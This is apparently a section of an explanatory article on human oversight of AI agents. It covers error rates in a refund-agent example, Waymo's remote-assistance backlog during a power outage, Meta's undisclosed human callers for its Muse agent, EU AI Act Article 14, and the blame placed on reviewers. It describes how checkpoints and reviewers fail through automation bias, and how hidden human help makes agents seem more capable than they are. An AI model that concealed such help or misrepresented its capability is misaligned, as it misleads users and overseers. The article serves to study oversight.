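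Letting the agent decide the 112 overflow requests would cost the shop £4,368 a day, because each rare request it handles unattended loses £39 on average. The shop would do better to let customers wait, handle the largest refunds first, or train other staff in advance. A tool that divides split payments correctly would help more, because it would remove the reason for most handovers.

Many agents do work that can wait. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues found in interviews that 15 of 20 systems could work without an immediate response, and that some teams processed requests in hourly or overnight batches. A queue is much more dangerous when the system has to act while it waits.

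### Waymo's stoppage in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis normally treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that this is the safest choice. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion, and Waymo temporarily suspended the service.

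Testimony at a later city hearing fits this explanation. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said the cars had coped without much trouble early in the power cut, but requests for help mounted by the evening. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars.

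The surge also affected people trying to reach the company. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency-services hotline 31 times and once waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. In a filing to the state regulator, San Francisco cited three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response. Waymo told the regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", but Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that it did not disclose how many cars had stalled.

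Staffing for average demand works only if requests for help are independent. If 1,000 cars each need help 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons, about 10 will need it at any moment, and almost never more than 20. In a power cut, hundreds of cars can need help at once for the same reason. The cars can also make each other's problems worse. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, pointed out that some of the robotaxis were blocking others, so remote staff might have had to free them in a particular order.

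Waymo responded by reducing the number of requests. The company can now tell its whole fleet about a regional power cut, so cars at dark traffic lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", Jain said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Waymo says it introduced the confirmations out of caution early in its deployment. Removing them makes sense if the cars can cross safely without help. The 7,000 crossings suggest that they often can, but Waymo has not said how many of those crossings followed a confirmation. Missy Cummings of George Mason University wants regulators to set rules for remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

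### Meta's human callers

Handing over a case also gives another person access to its contents. In September 2026, Meta was testing a "human concierge" for Muse, a personal agent that can phone businesses to book a haircut or ask for a quote. Contractors quietly made some of the calls. *Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, is based on internal company posts.

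One reason for the test was that some businesses refused to talk to a machine. An employee reported that an insurance company kept hanging up on Muse. A Meta vice-president said some tests indicated that human callers could raise the success rate to 95–98%. The vice-president said only that the rate for AI calls was lower, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

Meta had switched the feature on for half its employees, and some of them warned that contractors could receive sensitive information. One wrote that the company was "one bug away" from such a leak. Another learned from a transcript that a contractor had made a racist reference while negotiating the employee's internet bill. The vice-president admitted Meta should not have started the test without proper disclosure and said the company had withdrawn the feature for now. A spokesperson said employees' response had been overwhelmingly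 positive and any release would include proper disclosures.

This kind of hidden help also makes an agent look more capable than it is. Shivam's *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* gives the example of Google's Duplex, which phoned restaurants to make reservations. In 2019, people started about a quarter of its calls and had to step in on 15% of the rest, so about 36% of calls involved human help.

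The refund shop should tell customers that a clerk may read their case. It should also limit what the clerk sees to the order, the payment record and the relevant messages. The clerk can take over without seeing full card numbers or the customer's other conversations.

### The combined effect of the layers

With no safeguards, the refund agent makes 31 mistakes a day. Now suppose that the shop sends all 100 less usual and rare requests to clerks, who get 3% of them wrong, and that an automatic check catches 90% of the agent's 9 mistakes on ordinary requests. The remaining mistakes are:

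- clerks' mistakes on the 100 handovers: 100 × 3% = 3.0
- ordinary mistakes that the check misses: 9 × 10% = 0.9
- clerks' mistakes on the 8.1 refunds that the check blocks: 8.1 × 3% = 0.2

That makes about 4 mistakes a day. If clerks handled all 1,000 requests at the same error rate, they would make 30, so this division of labour produces fewer mistakes than either the agent or the clerks working alone.

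The result depends on the router sending requests to the right place. According to a summary by Fox Rothschild (2025), the EDPS lists as a myth the idea that automated systems reliably hand over control in unusual situations. Suppose the router leaves 5 rare requests with the agent. The agent gets 3.5 of them wrong on average, and the check, which is weaker on rare cases, catches only 20% of those errors.

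The result also depends on clerks judging each case independently. The agent would get 22 of the 100 handovers wrong, and clerks who see its proposed refunds may accept some of those errors. The table uses acceptance rates of 35% and 86%. The physicians gave up a right answer for the system's wrong one 35% of the time, and the paid testers approved a dangerous command 86% of the time. In the table, clerks still get 3% of the other cases wrong.

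| What happens | Mistakes a day |
|---|---|
| No safeguards | 31 |
| Everything works as planned | 4.1 |
| The agent keeps 5 rare requests | 6.8 |
| Clerks accept 35% of the agent's wrong proposals | 11.6 |
| The agent keeps 5 rare requests, and clerks accept 35% | 13.1 |
| Clerks accept 86% of the agent's wrong proposals | 22.5 |

These rates are for physicians and software testers, not shop clerks, so they only indicate a possible range. Within that range, clerks' deference to the agent does more damage than the routing errors. The shop can avoid much of this deference by showing clerks the records the agent found but withholding its proposed refund until they have made their own decision. The proposal is a particularly poor starting point on rare requests, where the agent is wrong 70% of the time.

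A surge makes the clerks less reliable too. If they hurry through 280 cases a day and their error rate rises to 10%, they make 28 mistakes on those cases. The agent would have got 148 of them wrong, so the handovers still prevent most of the errors.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, including many that companies use for hiring or for deciding who gets credit. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. As appropriate, they must enable the people in charge to:

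- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

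These rules do not apply yet. High-risk obligations, including human oversight, were originally due to take effect in summer 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal*). An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The high-risk rules for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law will not apply until 2028, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. An ordinary refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

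Article 14 requires the means of oversight but sets no minimum for how many errors reviewers must catch. Even if a company warns its reviewers about automation bias and gives them an override button, they might still accept most wrong outputs. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and were free to ignore ChatGPT. The law firm DLA Piper considers the EDPS checklist more practical because it covers whether an organisation has trained its reviewers and documented how oversight works.

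### Whether checkpoints mainly shift the blame

Passi and Singh warn that a reviewer can become a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for a failure as the front of a car absorbs a crash. They criticise the 2025 announcement of an agent for ChatGPT, in which OpenAI assured users that they were "always in control". If the refund shop requires one clerk to approve 1,000 refunds a day, its records will show the clerk's name beside every mistake, even though nobody could properly review that many refunds.

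Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It says regulators should ask whether people are able to monitor agents and intervene. The company benefits commercially when its agents stop less often, but the results from its paid testers support its point about routine approvals.

Passi and Singh still want people to oversee agents, with responsibility shared between the companies that build the agents and the organisations that use them. Builders should make an agent's work easier to inspect and its limits easier to set. Organisations should give reviewers time, training and authority, keep records that others can audit, and have clear procedures for reporting failures.

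The evidence on how well people catch errors supports this reply. Physicians who worked out their own answer first and could then check the system's sources resisted wrong advice far more often than testers rejected a dangerous command that appeared among routine requests. The tasks and the people were too different for a direct comparison, but the conditions they worked under probably explain part of the gap, and the employer controls those conditions. If the shop tests its clerks with planted wrong refunds, finds that they approve most of them and changes nothing, the shop is more responsible than the clerk for the next wrong refund.
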